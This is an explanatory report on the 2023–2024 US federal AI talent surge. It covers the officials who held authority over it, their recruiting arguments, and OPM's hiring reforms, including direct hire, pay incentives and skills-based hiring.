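# The officials who led the US AI and Technology Talent Task Force and the federal AI talent surge

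## The hiring effort and who had authority over it

The AI talent surge was a drive to quickly recruit specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) into many US federal agencies at once. President Joe Biden (2023) started it on 30 October 2023 with *Executive Order 14110*. Most of the order deals with other matters, such as safety tests for powerful AI models, but section 10.2 covers hiring. In that section, Biden also created the AI and Technology Talent Task Force, a group of officials who would speed up and track the hiring. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

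No one had full authority over the surge, but the four officials most associated with it each had some. Arati Prabhakar directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. Mina Hsiang ran the US Digital Service (USDS), a White House team of technologists who worked with agencies. Kiran Ahuja, and then Rob Shriver, headed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for most of the civil service.

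### Why the government wanted AI specialists

The government was already using AI in its own work and also had to write and enforce rules for AI that others built. In section 2(g) of the order, Biden called for more "internal capacity to regulate, govern, and support responsible use of AI", and he asked for people from procurement, ethics and law as well as from technology. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to the president, also called for people to build infrastructure for research and oversee federal spending on it. The U.S. Digital Service's *A call to service for AI talent in the federal government* gives more practical examples. AI might help staff process applications for disability benefits faster, and a regulator needs engineers to help make sure that hiring software is free of unfair bias.

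Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, said the order's talent provisions were among the things President Biden asked about most while going through the text, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024).

It is harder to say how large the shortage was. According to The Washington Post's *The Government Has a Workforce Crisis* (2024), less than 1 percent of PhDs who specialize in AI were going into public service, so the surge might turn out to be a "talent blip". But PhDs are a narrow measure, because the surge also included hiring lawyers, product managers and recruiters. In a quick Task Force survey of federal employees, more than half of respondents thought their organizations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI. Only 161 people from 36 agencies answered, out of a civilian workforce of 2.2 million,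 so the survey suggests a gap but is far too small to measure it.

### Who counted as an AI hire

Biden used the phrase "AI and AI-enabling talent" several times in section 10.2, but it is not among the order's 33 defined terms. The Task Force took its definition from a memo by Shalanda Young, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), is mainly about how agencies should govern their use of AI, and it required each of them to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. As the Task Force cited it, the memo's term "AI and AI-enabling roles" covers people whose positions and major duties are "important for successful and responsible AI outcomes".

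The surge covered a wide range of jobs. The Task Force's examples include data scientists and software engineers who build and test models, economists and sociologists who study the effects of AI on society, privacy and civil rights lawyers, managers who run the introduction of new AI products, and the technical recruiters who hire all these people. A recruiter who never worked on a model could properly count as a hire under the surge.

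Press coverage tended to blur the distinction between "AI-specific" and "AI-enabling" roles. Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* (2024) described about 75 percent of the 114 technologists due to join through two fellowship programs in 2024 as people who "work on AI". The Task Force's report classed only 35 of the 114, or about 31 percent, as "AI-specific", with 51 as "AI-enabling" and 28 as neither.

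Young signed the memo on 28 March 2024, only three days before the end of the period covered by the Task Force's first count of hires. Agencies may have known the wording earlier, since the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had published a draft in November 2023. The definition did not last long, because the Trump administration rescinded Young's memo and replaced it with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

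### What section 10.2 required

Biden set deadlines that all ran from the day he signed the order. Three tasks were due within 45 days, by 14 December 2023. The directors of OSTP and OMB had to identify the fields of government work that most needed AI talent, the kinds of talent to recruit first, and the faster hiring routes to use. The Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy had to convene the Task Force. The third task, drawing up hiring plans and starting to carry them out, fell to USDS, the Presidential Innovation Fellows (senior technologists who spend a year in an agency), the US Digital Corps (a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers), OPM and the talent programs inside agencies. These recruiters therefore had to start work by the same date that the two directors had to decide whom to recruit.

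OPM had to meet the next deadlines. Within 60 days, by 29 December, its director had to review the evidence on whether agencies needed looser hiring rules, chiefly direct hire authority, which lets an agency appoint a qualified applicant without the usual rating, ranking and veterans' preference steps. Biden left it to the director to grant this authority where she found it "appropriate". Within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, OPM had to organize a pooled hiring action, in which several agencies recruit together and subject experts help assess the applicants. OPM had 120 days to issue guidance on pay incentives.

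The most tasks were due at the 180-day deadline, 27 April 2024. OPM had to issue agencies a policy on skills-based hiring, which means choosing candidates by tested skills instead of degrees or past job titles. It also had to set up a working group of personnel staff and technical recruiters, and to consider knowledge of data and AI in a review of the qualifications for the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers. The Secretary of Defense had to report on obstacles to hiring certain noncitizens. The Task Force had to give the president a progress report with recommendations, which it dated 26 April, a day before the deadline.

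Apart from the report, the Task Force had three standing duties: to share good hiring practices among agencies, to coordinate the fellowship and talent programs, and to convene a forum where AI staff from different agencies could share their experience. None of these duties allowed it to appoint anyone or to make an agency do so.

### Who held which power

| Office | Holder | Time in office | Powers over the surge |
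|---|---|---|---|
| White House Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy | Bruce Reed | January 2021 to January 2025 | Convened the Task Force |
| Director of OSTP | Arati Prabhakar | October 2022 to January 2025 | Chose priority fields and types of talent jointly with OMB; coordinated with Reed on the Task Force |
| Director of OMB | Shalanda Young | From March 2022 | Shared both OSTP tasks; advised OPM on hiring rules |
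| Director of OPM | Kiran Ahuja | June 2021 to May 2024 | Sat on the Task Force; controlled hiring rules |
| Acting director of OPM | Rob Shriver | From May 2024 (deputy director from December 2022) | Took over Ahuja's powers |
| Administrator of USDS | Mina Hsiang | September 2021 to January 2025 | Recruited technologists for USDS and helped agencies with hiring |

Reed is the least known of these people in connection with the surge, but on paper he had the strongest claim to have led the Task Force. Under the order, he was to convene it "in coordination with" Prabhakar and Young, whom the Senate had confirmed as director of OMB by 61 votes to 36 in March 2022 (Padilla, 2022). The Task Force later described all three offices as its conveners, which makes them sound more equal than the order did. Reed also convened the White House AI Council, a separate body of senior officials from many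 departments, which met on 29 January 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, 2024).

The OPM director came next on Biden's list, as a member. The other seats went to the presidential personnel office, the councils of agency personnel chiefs and data officers, the interagency council on AI, the agencies' talent programs, and the Technology Transformation Services, a branch of the General Services Administration that runs the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps. Government Executive's *Biden administration plans a multi-agency effort to surge AI recruitment* names the branch's director, Ann Lewis, as a member. Biden's list did not name USDS. Hsiang could have qualified under the talent programs category, but the membership list that the Task Force published in April 2024 does not include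 that category.

So many offices were involved that it was easy to credit the wrong one. In January 2024 the White House said the Task Force had "spearheaded" a large hiring action for data scientists. This appears to be the pooled hiring that Biden had assigned to the OPM director.

Agencies decided whom to appoint. In the Task Force's first count, through 31 March 2024, agencies hiring on their own made more than 150 of the roughly 172 hires, and USDS made one. Funding depended on Congress, and the Task Force's first recommendation in its report was that Congress pay for AI and technology staff. Biden requested modest sums in his budget, $20 million for such staff at USDS and $5 million for a recruiting effort at OPM.

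### The four officials

Prabhakar, an engineer and applied physicist, had already run two federal research agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. At OSTP she was also the president's chief adviser on science and technology and a member of the Cabinet, according to the White House's *Director's Office*. These roles gave her access to the president and a public platform. Her formal power over the surge was narrower. She and Young could set its priorities, but she had no say over hiring rules.

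Hsiang had worked on the rescue of HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website whose troubled launch led the Obama administration to create USDS in 2014, and then helped to start it. OMB announced her appointment as administrator on 2 September 2021, according to Axios' *New boss for government's tech "SWAT team"*, though the Shorenstein Center's *Mina Hsiang, former Administrator of the United States Digital Service* dates her tenure from August. Her team of about 200 could help another agency find AI staff, as they did at the Department of Veterans Affairs, or try out AI, as they did at Homeland Security, but the agency remained the employer.

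Ahuja held the power that mattered most to a hiring manager, because an agency could not skip the slow steps in hiring without permission from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The Senate had confirmed her in June 2021. OPM announced her departure in *Kiran Ahuja to Step Down as Longest Serving OPM Director* (2024) on 16 April 2024, ten days before the Task Force finished its report. The announcement includes a long list of her achievements, with one line on the surge, which says she "led as a strategic partner" to the White House and the agencies "as a member" of the Task Force. Of these two phrases, only "as a member" matches the order.

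Shriver, her deputy, succeeded her as acting director in May. He was a lawyer who had begun his career at a federal employees' union and spent nearly nine years at OPM in various posts, and the Senate had confirmed him as deputy director on 20 December 2022, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Robert Shriver, Acting Director* (2024). As acting director he also chaired the council of agency personnel chiefs (CHCO Council, *Rob Shriver*), which had its own Task Force seat. Government Executive's *Shriver assumes acting OPM director role* explained that the law on vacancies let him serve for 210 days, until 2 December 2024, unless Biden nominated him for the permanent job.

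Ahuja left OPM on 6 May 2024, nine days after the 180-day deadline, so every OPM task due by that deadline fell within her time as director. Shriver inherited the one remaining dated task, new qualifications for senior executives due within a year of the order, and the slower work of getting agencies to use the rules Ahuja had issued.

### The staff who spoke and recruited for the surge

Officials below this level did much of the public speaking. Deirdre Mulligan was Principal Deputy US Chief Technology Officer, and ExecutiveGov's *White House Issues Progress Report on Initiatives From Executive Order* attributed the January 2024 call for applicants to her and Hsiang. In *Growing the Commitment to Public Service in the Technology Ecosystem*, Mulligan (2024) wrote that the surge aimed to carry out the priorities in Biden's order. Her post is signed, but much of it repeats, almost word for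 word, the unsigned letter that the Task Force had sent the president seven weeks earlier, so it adds little independent evidence. She toned down the letter's claim that the new employees "have written policy" on the government's use of AI, saying instead that they "have helped develop" it.

Olivia Zhu, assistant director for AI policy at OSTP, gave updates on the hiring at conferences and to reporters, including one covered in GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*. She had joined the government as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, one of the routes she was promoting, after working at Google, Microsoft, Pinterest and Amazon, according to FedScoop's *Olivia Zhu*.

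Angelica Quirarte did the recruiting. According to Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, she had organized Tech to Gov, a series of online job fairs that link technologists with government employers, before Biden officials hired her in early 2024 to bring in AI specialists. GovFresh's *Angelica Quirarte* lists her as a senior advisor at OMB working on the federal workforce, cybersecurity and AI.

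## How Prabhakar and Hsiang made the case for joining government

Prabhakar and Hsiang both had to attract people who could earn more at a technology company, and both argued that the work itself was a good enough reason to join. Prabhakar talked mostly about research and managing the risks of AI, while Hsiang talked about public services that skilled technologists could improve, such as health coverage and veterans' benefits.

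### The three aims of the surge

The Biden administration used its recruiting page, *Join the National AI Talent Surge*, to ask for people who would help agencies use AI, help write and enforce rules for AI, or build research infrastructure and oversee federal research. The Task Force described these aims in almost the same words in its April 2024 report.

The administration argued for these aims at greater length in its "Call to Service" of 29 January 2024, which OSTP and the U.S. Digital Service each posted on their websites. The USDS copy has no byline. Hsiang may have helped write it, given ExecutiveGov's attribution, but it is safer to attribute the text to her office than to her.

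The Call to Service is a recruiting appeal, but it describes few jobs. Its examples of using AI are mostly tasks that software would do, such as predicting when air safety equipment will fail so that crews can repair it early. The part on regulation is more concrete, calling for software engineers, designers and AI specialists to work with policymakers and lawyers on harms such as discrimination in health care, fake intimate images and wrongful arrests caused by faulty facial recognition. The part on research lists programs instead of jobs, including standards for "red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make an AI model misbehave) and a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers data and computing power.

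Applicants could find more detail on the *Join the National AI Talent Surge* page, which listed seven routes into government for professionals. The Department of Homeland Security wanted people for an AI Corps whose work could include intercepting fentanyl and assessing damage after disasters. The Digital Corps offered its fellows a permanent job at the end of the fellowship. But in one version of the page, three of the seven routes (the Digital Corps, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and a Census Bureau fellowship) were closed until their next yearly round.

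### Prabhakar on research, regulation and talent from abroad

Shortly after Biden signed the order, Prabhakar said she was looking for "great people who want to serve their country and do big things", according to FedScoop's *OSTP director stresses importance of AI talent search following executive order*. She wanted experts in machine learning to drive research, and people who could think about how AI would affect people's lives and help the government "regulate and manage it". She reasoned that the country had to manage the risks of AI to get its benefits. She called the order's measures "only the first steps".

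In December 2023 she also said in FedScoop's *AI talent wanted* that agencies had to learn to use AI in creative and responsible ways so that government could "lead by example". She described the hiring as the next chapter of "a long American story" in which American children go into science and talented people arrive from around the world. The administration was trying to bring in "talent from everywhere", and its AI.gov website explained the immigration routes open to foreign experts.

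Immigration is a better answer to a national shortage of AI experts than to the government's own shortage. A foreign expert who moves to the United States may well join a company, and the government faced obstacles to hiring some noncitizens.

Prabhakar also said that OSTP was offering agencies "levers" to use when slow hiring or other problems got in their way. FedScoop gave as examples the groups of AI specialists recruited by the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps. OSTP could promote these programs but ran neither of them. Taking a fellow let an agency get around slow hiring for a year or two, but it did not speed up the agency's own hiring.

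In 2024 Prabhakar spoke more about money for research. In *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, Hendrix (2024) asked her whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had enough "muscle" to set standards for AI. She replied that NIST would need "much more resource". Biden had told it to start an AI safety institute and develop ways to assess whether advanced models are safe, and she thought this assessment was a hard research problem. She blamed Republican budget caps for a large cut in federal research spending, and noted that China had announced a 10 percent increase in the same week.

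That argument was aimed more at Congress and the public than at job applicants, though agencies need money to hire. She also told Hendrix that AI for public purposes went well beyond chatbots. Better weather forecasts or medicines might need models trained on sensor readings, biological data or clinical records. If she was right, the government needed both scientists who understood such data and people who could build language models. She returned to the subject of research funding that October, in an interview covered in Washington AI Network's *Arati Prabhakar, chief White House science advisor, calls for more federal investment* (2024).

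### Hsiang on public services

Hsiang made her fullest case in *USDS head Mina Hsiang wants Big Tech's best minds to help fix the government*, a 12 December 2023 episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. The host, Verge editor-in-chief Nilay Patel, asked whether people might one day deal with the government through an AI chatbot. Hsiang liked the idea, but said the government would set "a really high bar" because it could not give people wrong information about their Social Security benefits. She said this was why recruiting mattered so much, since agencies needed staff who knew how to build, tune and test these systems.

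This is a stronger argument than a general call to serve because it gives a reason why an agency cannot simply buy AI from a company. Hsiang told Patel that contractors already built almost all the software across government. Her teams, often about a dozen people, helped agencies decide what to build and how to manage the contractors. An agency with no experts of its own would struggle to tell whether an AI product worked.

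She then tried to show how much good a small team could do. In the previous three months, she said, USDS had helped more than 3 million people keep Medicaid, public health coverage for people on low incomes, by improving automatic renewals. It had also helped stop a software bug from removing another 500,000 people. "The problem and the impact should be deeply motivating," she told Patel. As she described it, the renewal work meant checking income against data that states could already get, which does not require advanced AI, so her case applied to technologists in general, including those who work on AI.

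Hsiang also stressed how few technologists the government had. USDS had 230 people, more than ever, and she still had to turn down requests every week. The whole civilian government employed far fewer engineers than one big technology company. She used the interview to recruit not only for her own team but also for the Presidential Innovation Fellows, the Digital Corps and other agencies.

On 18 April 2024, Hsiang made a similar appeal at the Tech to Gov job fair, which focused on AI jobs. Federal News Network reported that she told applicants they could work on projects affecting millions of Americans. She called federal work "one of the most challenging, but incredibly rewarding and fun things" she had done, and said applicants would bring rare skills to a place that "desperately needs them".

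When Axios interviewed her that June, she again talked about using AI in services. USDS was using it to sort records of calls to the Social Security Administration and find the causes of long waits, and was looking at tools to help staff answer questions faster. She said that people would still make the important decisions and that USDS wanted experienced technologists. In these interviews and at the fair, Hsiang said much less about regulating AI companies or strengthening research, Prabhakar's main subjects.

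### Low pay and slow hiring

The Task Force told Biden that "government cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles, and that this made it harder for agencies to compete for people with AI skills.

Lynne Parker, a former deputy US chief technology officer who had helped with an AI order in the first Trump administration, told FedScoop that there was a "shortage" of AI talent and that industry offered people "interesting problems" as well as higher pay. This weakens the part of Hsiang's appeal that relied on hard problems, because companies have them too. Hsiang's better argument was about who benefits from the work. Parker thought foreign-born graduates were the most immediate source of new experts, which supports Prabhakar's emphasis on immigration.

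Denise Zheng, chief AI officer at the consulting firm Accenture Federal Services, told Government Executive that AI talent was scarce "across all industries" and that the government was competing for it with technology companies, drug companies and universities.

The officials argued that the mission would make up for the lower pay. This had worked for USDS, which paid what Bloomberg Opinion columnist Dave Lee called "a relative pittance" but attracted people who would otherwise have worked at companies such as Google and Amazon. But USDS was small and its staff served for two years at most. It is easier to accept a pay cut for two years than for a whole career, and most of the surge's hires were going straight into agencies.

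Lazzaro (2024), in *Attention AI experts*, thought Hsiang had "a decent case" because many technology workers felt their industry had put profits ahead of people. That is plausible, though Lazzaro gave no survey or hiring data to support it.

Technology companies often pay their staff partly in shares, which can create a conflict of interest for someone who takes a government job. Hsiang, whose own investments had drawn scrutiny, told Patel that government ethics rules needed to "catch up" with this form of pay.

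Besides appealing to mission, the Task Force asked Congress to allow more generous pay for AI staff. It also argued that technology workers get less support for going into public service than lawyers do. It suggested that universities forgive the loans of technical graduates who join the government and encourage professors to spend sabbaticals there. Mulligan took up the same theme in June 2024 and promised that OSTP would highlight progress on it later that summer.

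After she left office, Hsiang spoke frankly about slow hiring in the Shorenstein Center's *Unlocked Q&A with Mina Hsiang*. At most agencies, she said, personnel staff with no technical background search résumés for words from the job description. Applicants who paste the whole description into their résumé will probably get through, while a strong candidate with a normal résumé very likely will not. The process can take "180 days at a minimum", and by then good candidates have often taken other jobs. Hiring managers may not want anyone on the final list, in which case they cancel the search and start again.

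This account is much gloomier than the one she gave applicants at the job fair. But she also told the Shorenstein Center that hiring could be "pretty straightforward" when an agency's leaders made it a priority. She thought agencies were too cautious, partly because their personnel offices feared criticism from OPM. She also faulted OMB, which included her own office, USDS, for scoring budget requests in a way that she said favored contractors over permanent staff.

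### What the rise in applications can show

Prabhakar told FedScoop that she was "thrilled" by the "enormous volume of wonderful resumes" that followed the order. Applications for AI jobs in early 2024 were double those in similar periods of the two previous years, according to the Task Force, even though the pay was low.

It is harder to show that the mission drew them. Technology companies had been laying off staff, and Hsiang told Patel that this was probably one reason USDS received a record number of applications in 2023. Officials had started Tech to Gov partly because so many technologists were looking for work. The administration had also created a single web page for federal AI jobs, which made them easier to find. Still, applications to the talent programs jumped sharply in the month after Biden signed the order. Layoffs that had gone on all year do not explain that timing very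 well, so the order and the publicity around it probably did bring in applicants.

But applying for a job takes far less commitment than accepting a lower salary. Hsiang later told the Shorenstein Center that large numbers of applications partly reflected "spray and pray", or applying for many jobs at once. USDS expected almost 6,000 applications in 2023 and planned to hire 1 to 2 percent of the applicants, or roughly 60 to 120 people. It could fill those places even if most of the country's best engineers never considered applying.

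The same is true of the surge as a whole. Thousands of people applied, and OPM (2024) counted just over 250 AI hires in about a year, so agencies did not lack applicants. The Task Force reported applications and hires, but not how many candidates turned down offers, what they could have earned elsewhere or how long the recruits stayed. Without those figures, it is unclear whether agencies got the people they most wanted. The appeal to mission evidently helped fill a few hundred jobs, but it remains unproven as a way to fill thousands.

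### What they said after leaving office

Both officials later criticized the loss of federal staff. Hsiang told the Shorenstein Center that USDS had spent years persuading agencies to hire their own technologists. Many of these recruits were still in their probationary period, usually the first year or two in a government job, when the Trump administration began firing probationary employees. She said they had done nothing wrong and were simply new to their jobs.

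She was open to major changes in the hiring system. When asked whether a new administration that was less afraid of risk might be a "necessary corrective", she called it "a tremendous opportunity". But she complained that the people now leading the changes lacked the expertise to make them work.

At a Harvard event in October 2025, Prabhakar condemned the removal of "thousands of people" from federal research agencies and the reversal of immigration policies that had brought in needed talent, according to *Former White House science advisor warns of lasting damage from Trump-era research* (Hughes, 2025). These were two of the groups she had wanted to attract in 2023. But she was talking about research staff in general, so we can't tell from her remarks how many of the surge's recruits lost their jobs. In FedScoop's *Ex-OSTP director*, she said the damage would last for many years even if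 the government reversed the cuts immediately.

Prabhakar was still promoting publicly funded research in August 2026, in Alchemist Accelerator's podcast *How Public R&D Powers AI & Breakthrough Innovation with Arati Prabhakar* (2026). At Harvard she had given an example of AI work that she thought companies could not do alone. She wanted a model reliable enough for the Food and Drug Administration to use to speed up clinical trials, and called this "an inherently public function".

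## How Ahuja and Shriver treated the surge as a reform of hiring rules

Thousands of people applied for AI jobs after Biden signed his order, but agencies still had to put them through a hiring process that Hsiang later said could take at least 180 days. Ahuja and Shriver worked on that process. OPM could decide which steps an agency had to follow and what evidence of ability it should look for. It could also help agencies pay more, within limits set by Congress.

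Some of this work predated the surge. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress had told OPM to list the skills AI staff need and to create or update a job series (an official category of federal jobs) for them. OPM also had to estimate how many AI staff each agency had and forecast how many it would need in two and five years. The deadline passed in July 2022, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). OPM published the list of skills in July 2023, a year late and almost four months before Biden's order.

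### Direct hire

Ahuja issued the main shortcut on 29 December 2023, the last day Biden had allowed, in a memo to the heads of departments and agencies, OPM's *Government-wide Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). She let agencies use direct hire for four job series:

- IT specialist (series 2210)
- computer scientist working on AI (1550)
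- computer engineer working on AI (0854)
- management and program analyst (0343)

*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, says the authority covers grades GS-9 to GS-15 of the General Schedule, the government's main pay scale. Biden had asked Ahuja to review the need at all grades, but she left out the lowest eight, where many new graduates start.

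In an ordinary competition, an agency advertises a job, checks who is qualified, and sorts those people into groups by rating. Veterans go ahead of the others in their group, and the manager has to choose from the top group. Under direct hire, the manager can choose any qualified applicant. The agency still has to advertise the job publicly, assess whether applicants can do it, and vet the person it picks.

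This saves time, but veterans lose their advantage, and other applicants have less assurance that the agency compared everyone carefully. Ahuja required agencies to send OPM quarterly reports on the people they hired this way. She set the authority to expire on 31 December 2028, but OPM can end it sooner.

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force reported in April 2024 that agencies had used direct hire in about 30 percent of their announcements for AI and AI-enabling jobs since the order. The share may be low partly because the count began two months before Ahuja's memo and included many AI-enabling jobs, such as those for lawyers and economists, that were outside her four series. The Task Force's best example was the Department of Homeland Security, which was using direct hire to bring in 50 technologists for its AI Corps.

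The Task Force also listed six job series, the four in the memo plus data scientists and operations researchers. Those two may have come under a separate direct hire authority for science and cybersecurity jobs, which Ahuja had extended and amended in September 2023. OPM widened the cybersecurity part again in 2024 to cover more types of engineers and IT specialists, according to FedScoop.

In its reviews of agencies' staffing for fiscal year 2024, OPM found that several were using direct hire, fellowships and staff exchanges for AI jobs. But most agencies were focused on appointing a chief AI officer and filling other core roles, such as those in governance, risk management and infrastructure. Faster rules for hiring computer scientists would help fill only some of these jobs.

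GAO concluded that OPM had fully carried out the four hiring tasks that Biden had assigned to it alone and that were due before April 2024. This is good evidence that OPM did what he asked, but not that hiring got faster, which GAO did not set out to measure. GAO cited OPM's own account for the finding that OPM had reviewed the need for direct hire.

### Temporary appointments

In the same memo, Ahuja let agencies hire temporary staff to help carry out Biden's order through "Schedule A", a set of exceptions to the normal competitive hiring process. She limited these appointments to two years and barred agencies from using them for technical AI jobs. An agency could hire someone this way to write policy or run a program, for example, but not a machine learning engineer. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024) described the same limits.

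The Task Force, however, told Biden that the appointments could last "up to four years". It gave no source for the longer period. None of the OPM memos listed by the Chief Human Capital Officers Council between Ahuja's memo and 1 May 2024 appears to change the two-year limit. Two years is the safer figure because Ahuja's memo gave agencies the power to make these appointments.

### Pay

OPM could do less about pay. Biden had asked only for guidance on using existing pay rules, which Ahuja (2024) issued on 27 February in *Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs*. Agencies could offer a new employee in a hard-to-fill job up to 25 percent of basic pay for each year the person agreed to stay, for up to four years. Someone with basic pay of $120,000 who agreed to stay four years could in principle get another $120,000 in total. Agencies could also repay up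 to $10,000 a year of an employee's student loans, to a limit of $60,000, and start a well-qualified recruit at a higher step within the grade.

Ahuja pointed out that these tools worked together with direct hire. An agency normally has to show that a job is hard to fill before it pays a recruitment incentive, but it needed no further evidence if OPM had approved direct hire for the job. An agency could also pay a retention incentive to someone who seemed likely to leave, without waiting for that person to get an outside offer.

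Agencies could use most of these tools without asking OPM. They needed its approval for a few, including special salary rates for a whole group of staff, very high pay for jobs that need exceptional expertise, and incentives above the normal limits (up to 50 percent). But the memo provided no money, and Ahuja told managers to plan "within available budget", so an agency could pay a 25 percent incentive only if its existing budget covered it.

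Further changes required legislation, so OPM sent Congress a proposal to raise the limits on special salary rates for cybersecurity, IT, science and engineering jobs, on pay for exceptional experts, and on student loan repayments. OPM also wanted the power to let agencies pay larger retention incentives without its approval, and to create new payments for critical skills and for being on call. The Task Force included this proposal in its recommendations to Biden.

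### Skills instead of degrees

Ahuja issued her guidance on skills-based hiring on Monday 29 April 2024, two days after Biden's deadline, which had fallen on a Saturday. One of her reasons was that AI changes quickly, and she warned in the memo that new skills "may not yet be captured in traditional education or certification frameworks", according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

The guidance lists 43 general and 14 technical competencies, meaning abilities that matter for AI work. OPM had published the same number of each in July 2023, and then consulted experts, held focus groups and surveyed agencies. The new version sets out the competencies by grade, so a manager can use it to decide what to expect of a GS-9 and of a GS-14.

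Agencies that hire on this basis have to use validated assessments, which are tests with a demonstrated link to the job. The memo's examples include cognitive tests and structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions. This is fairer to people without degrees, but it takes more work than checking for a degree, because a good test of machine learning skills needs someone who understands the field.

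OPM had already tried a version of this in its pooled hiring of data scientists. GAO found that ten experts from nine agencies met to decide which skills the job needed and how to assess them. OPM advertised the job in January 2024. In pooled hiring, applicants who pass can agree to share their applications, so other agencies can benefit from the experts' work and hire them without starting again.

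An imagined applicant helps show how the rules fit together. Dana has no degree, but she taught herself machine learning and has spent six years building models for a hospital chain. She applies for a job as an IT specialist at grade GS-12. (A computer scientist job would be a worse choice, since that series normally requires a degree.)

The agency uses OPM's list to pick the skills the job needs and advertises the job publicly. Dana answers the same technical questions as the other applicants in a structured interview, and the agency finds her qualified. Because the agency is using direct hire, the manager can offer her the job without ranking her against the other qualified applicants, even if one of them is a veteran. The agency sets her pay at a higher step because of her experience and pays her a recruitment incentive. She has to pass vetting before she starts.

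Dana's agency could have chosen differently at almost every stage. It could have run an ordinary competition, let personnel staff search her résumé for keywords, or offered her the lowest pay for the grade. Ahuja's memos made a better process possible but left agencies to decide whether to use it.

Her two main reforms could also conflict. A manager in a hurry might use direct hire to appoint the first applicant who meets the minimum requirements, when a skills test would have found a better one. The Task Force seems to have recognized that tests alone were not enough. It suggested that Biden have OPM pilot a redesign of how agencies classify jobs, set minimum qualifications and assess applicants, so that all three used the same description of skills. It also reported plans for a four-month pilot to teach hiring staff how to recruit technologists.

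### Shriver and the main IT job series

Shriver, who was still deputy director, announced a larger change on the same day that Ahuja issued her guidance. At a White House event on cybersecurity jobs, he said OPM would move the whole 2210 series, the government's main category for IT staff, to skills-based hiring. He said OPM had chosen the series because it covered most of the government's technical hires and nearly 100,000 current employees.

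He made much the same case as Ahuja, but more bluntly. MeriTalk reported him saying that the government needed people with AI skills and that "we can't be fussy about how people got them". He gave AI as one of several reasons, and mentioned that the series included many cybersecurity staff. The plan would therefore affect far more people than the surge, which was hiring hundreds of people outside the Defense Department.

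In MeriTalk's account, Harry Coker, the National Cyber Director, gave the target date, telling the event that "we'll get it done by the summer of 2025", though the date is often attached to Shriver's announcement. OPM said in an unsigned statement that it was reviewing the series' qualification rules and would use the project to expand skills-based hiring elsewhere in fiscal year 2025. Shriver left OPM when the administration changed, before the work was due to finish.

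In November 2024, when Shriver was acting director, OPM published a list of what it had done for the surge, including the direct hire authority and the skills guidance. The list shows what his agency wanted credit for, but it is unsigned, so the wording may not be his.

### Ho's "talent blip" and OPM's answer

In February 2024 Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who directs a research lab on government and technology, praised OPM's actions since Biden's order, including direct hire. But he criticized its "puzzling delays and lack of transparency" over the AI in Government Act. He told Nextgov/FCW by email that the talent surge could become a "talent blip" without the forecast and the job series that Congress had required.

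Ho had a good point. Direct hire helps an agency fill a job it already knows it needs. A forecast would help it plan and ask for money for the jobs it will need in five years, and a job series would make AI staff easier to count and give them a clearer career path. Without either, an agency may hire a burst of people while the White House is paying attention and then stop.

Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired a House subcommittee, had made the same complaint at a hearing on 17 January 2024. She said OPM had been told to identify gaps in AI talent and create a job series, and "has done neither", according to MeriTalk. OPM told Nextgov/FCW the next month that it had finished the estimates and forecasts. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* had found in December 2023 that the work was incomplete, and Nextgov/FCW noted that OPM had given GAO no documents to prove otherwise.

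OPM gave its fuller answer on 29 April in a third document, separate from Ahuja's memo of the same day. In *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, Hinton (2024), then an associate director at OPM, explained that OPM would not create a separate AI series because AI work was spread across many occupations. Agencies could instead add "Artificial Intelligence" in parentheses to the title of an existing job, such as computer scientist.

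This is a reasonable way to describe the work, since an economist who builds AI models is still an economist. But it makes AI staff harder to count, and the guidance set two thresholds. Hinton's covering memo reserved the AI title for people who do AI work "the majority of the time". The attached questions and answers counted a job as an AI position if AI work took up at least 25 percent of the employee's time and the job met several other tests. Someone who spent a third of the week on AI could therefore hold an AI position without qualifying for the title.

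Hinton said that OPM had completed the forecast but was handling it separately from the guidance. By May 2024, GAO agreed that OPM had produced both the estimate and the forecast, but found that OPM had neither created nor updated a job series. GAO therefore left its recommendation open.

OPM had answered about half of Ho's criticism. It had made the forecast, but agencies and the public could not find the numbers in the April guidance. It had openly rejected a single job series for AI, and Congress's auditors did not accept the new job titles as a substitute.

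### What remains in 2026

Trump revoked the order that prompted the direct hire authority in January 2025, but this did not cancel Ahuja's memo, and agencies can use the authority until the end of 2028 unless OPM withdraws it. The temporary appointments are less useful now because their purpose was to carry out the revoked order. OPM also has new standards for technology jobs, the part of the workforce that Shriver wanted to change first.

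In December 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the AI Talent Act, which would set up teams in agencies to improve how they recruit and assess technologists, according to Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent* (2025). Ahuja's guidance had relied on agencies to find this expertise themselves.

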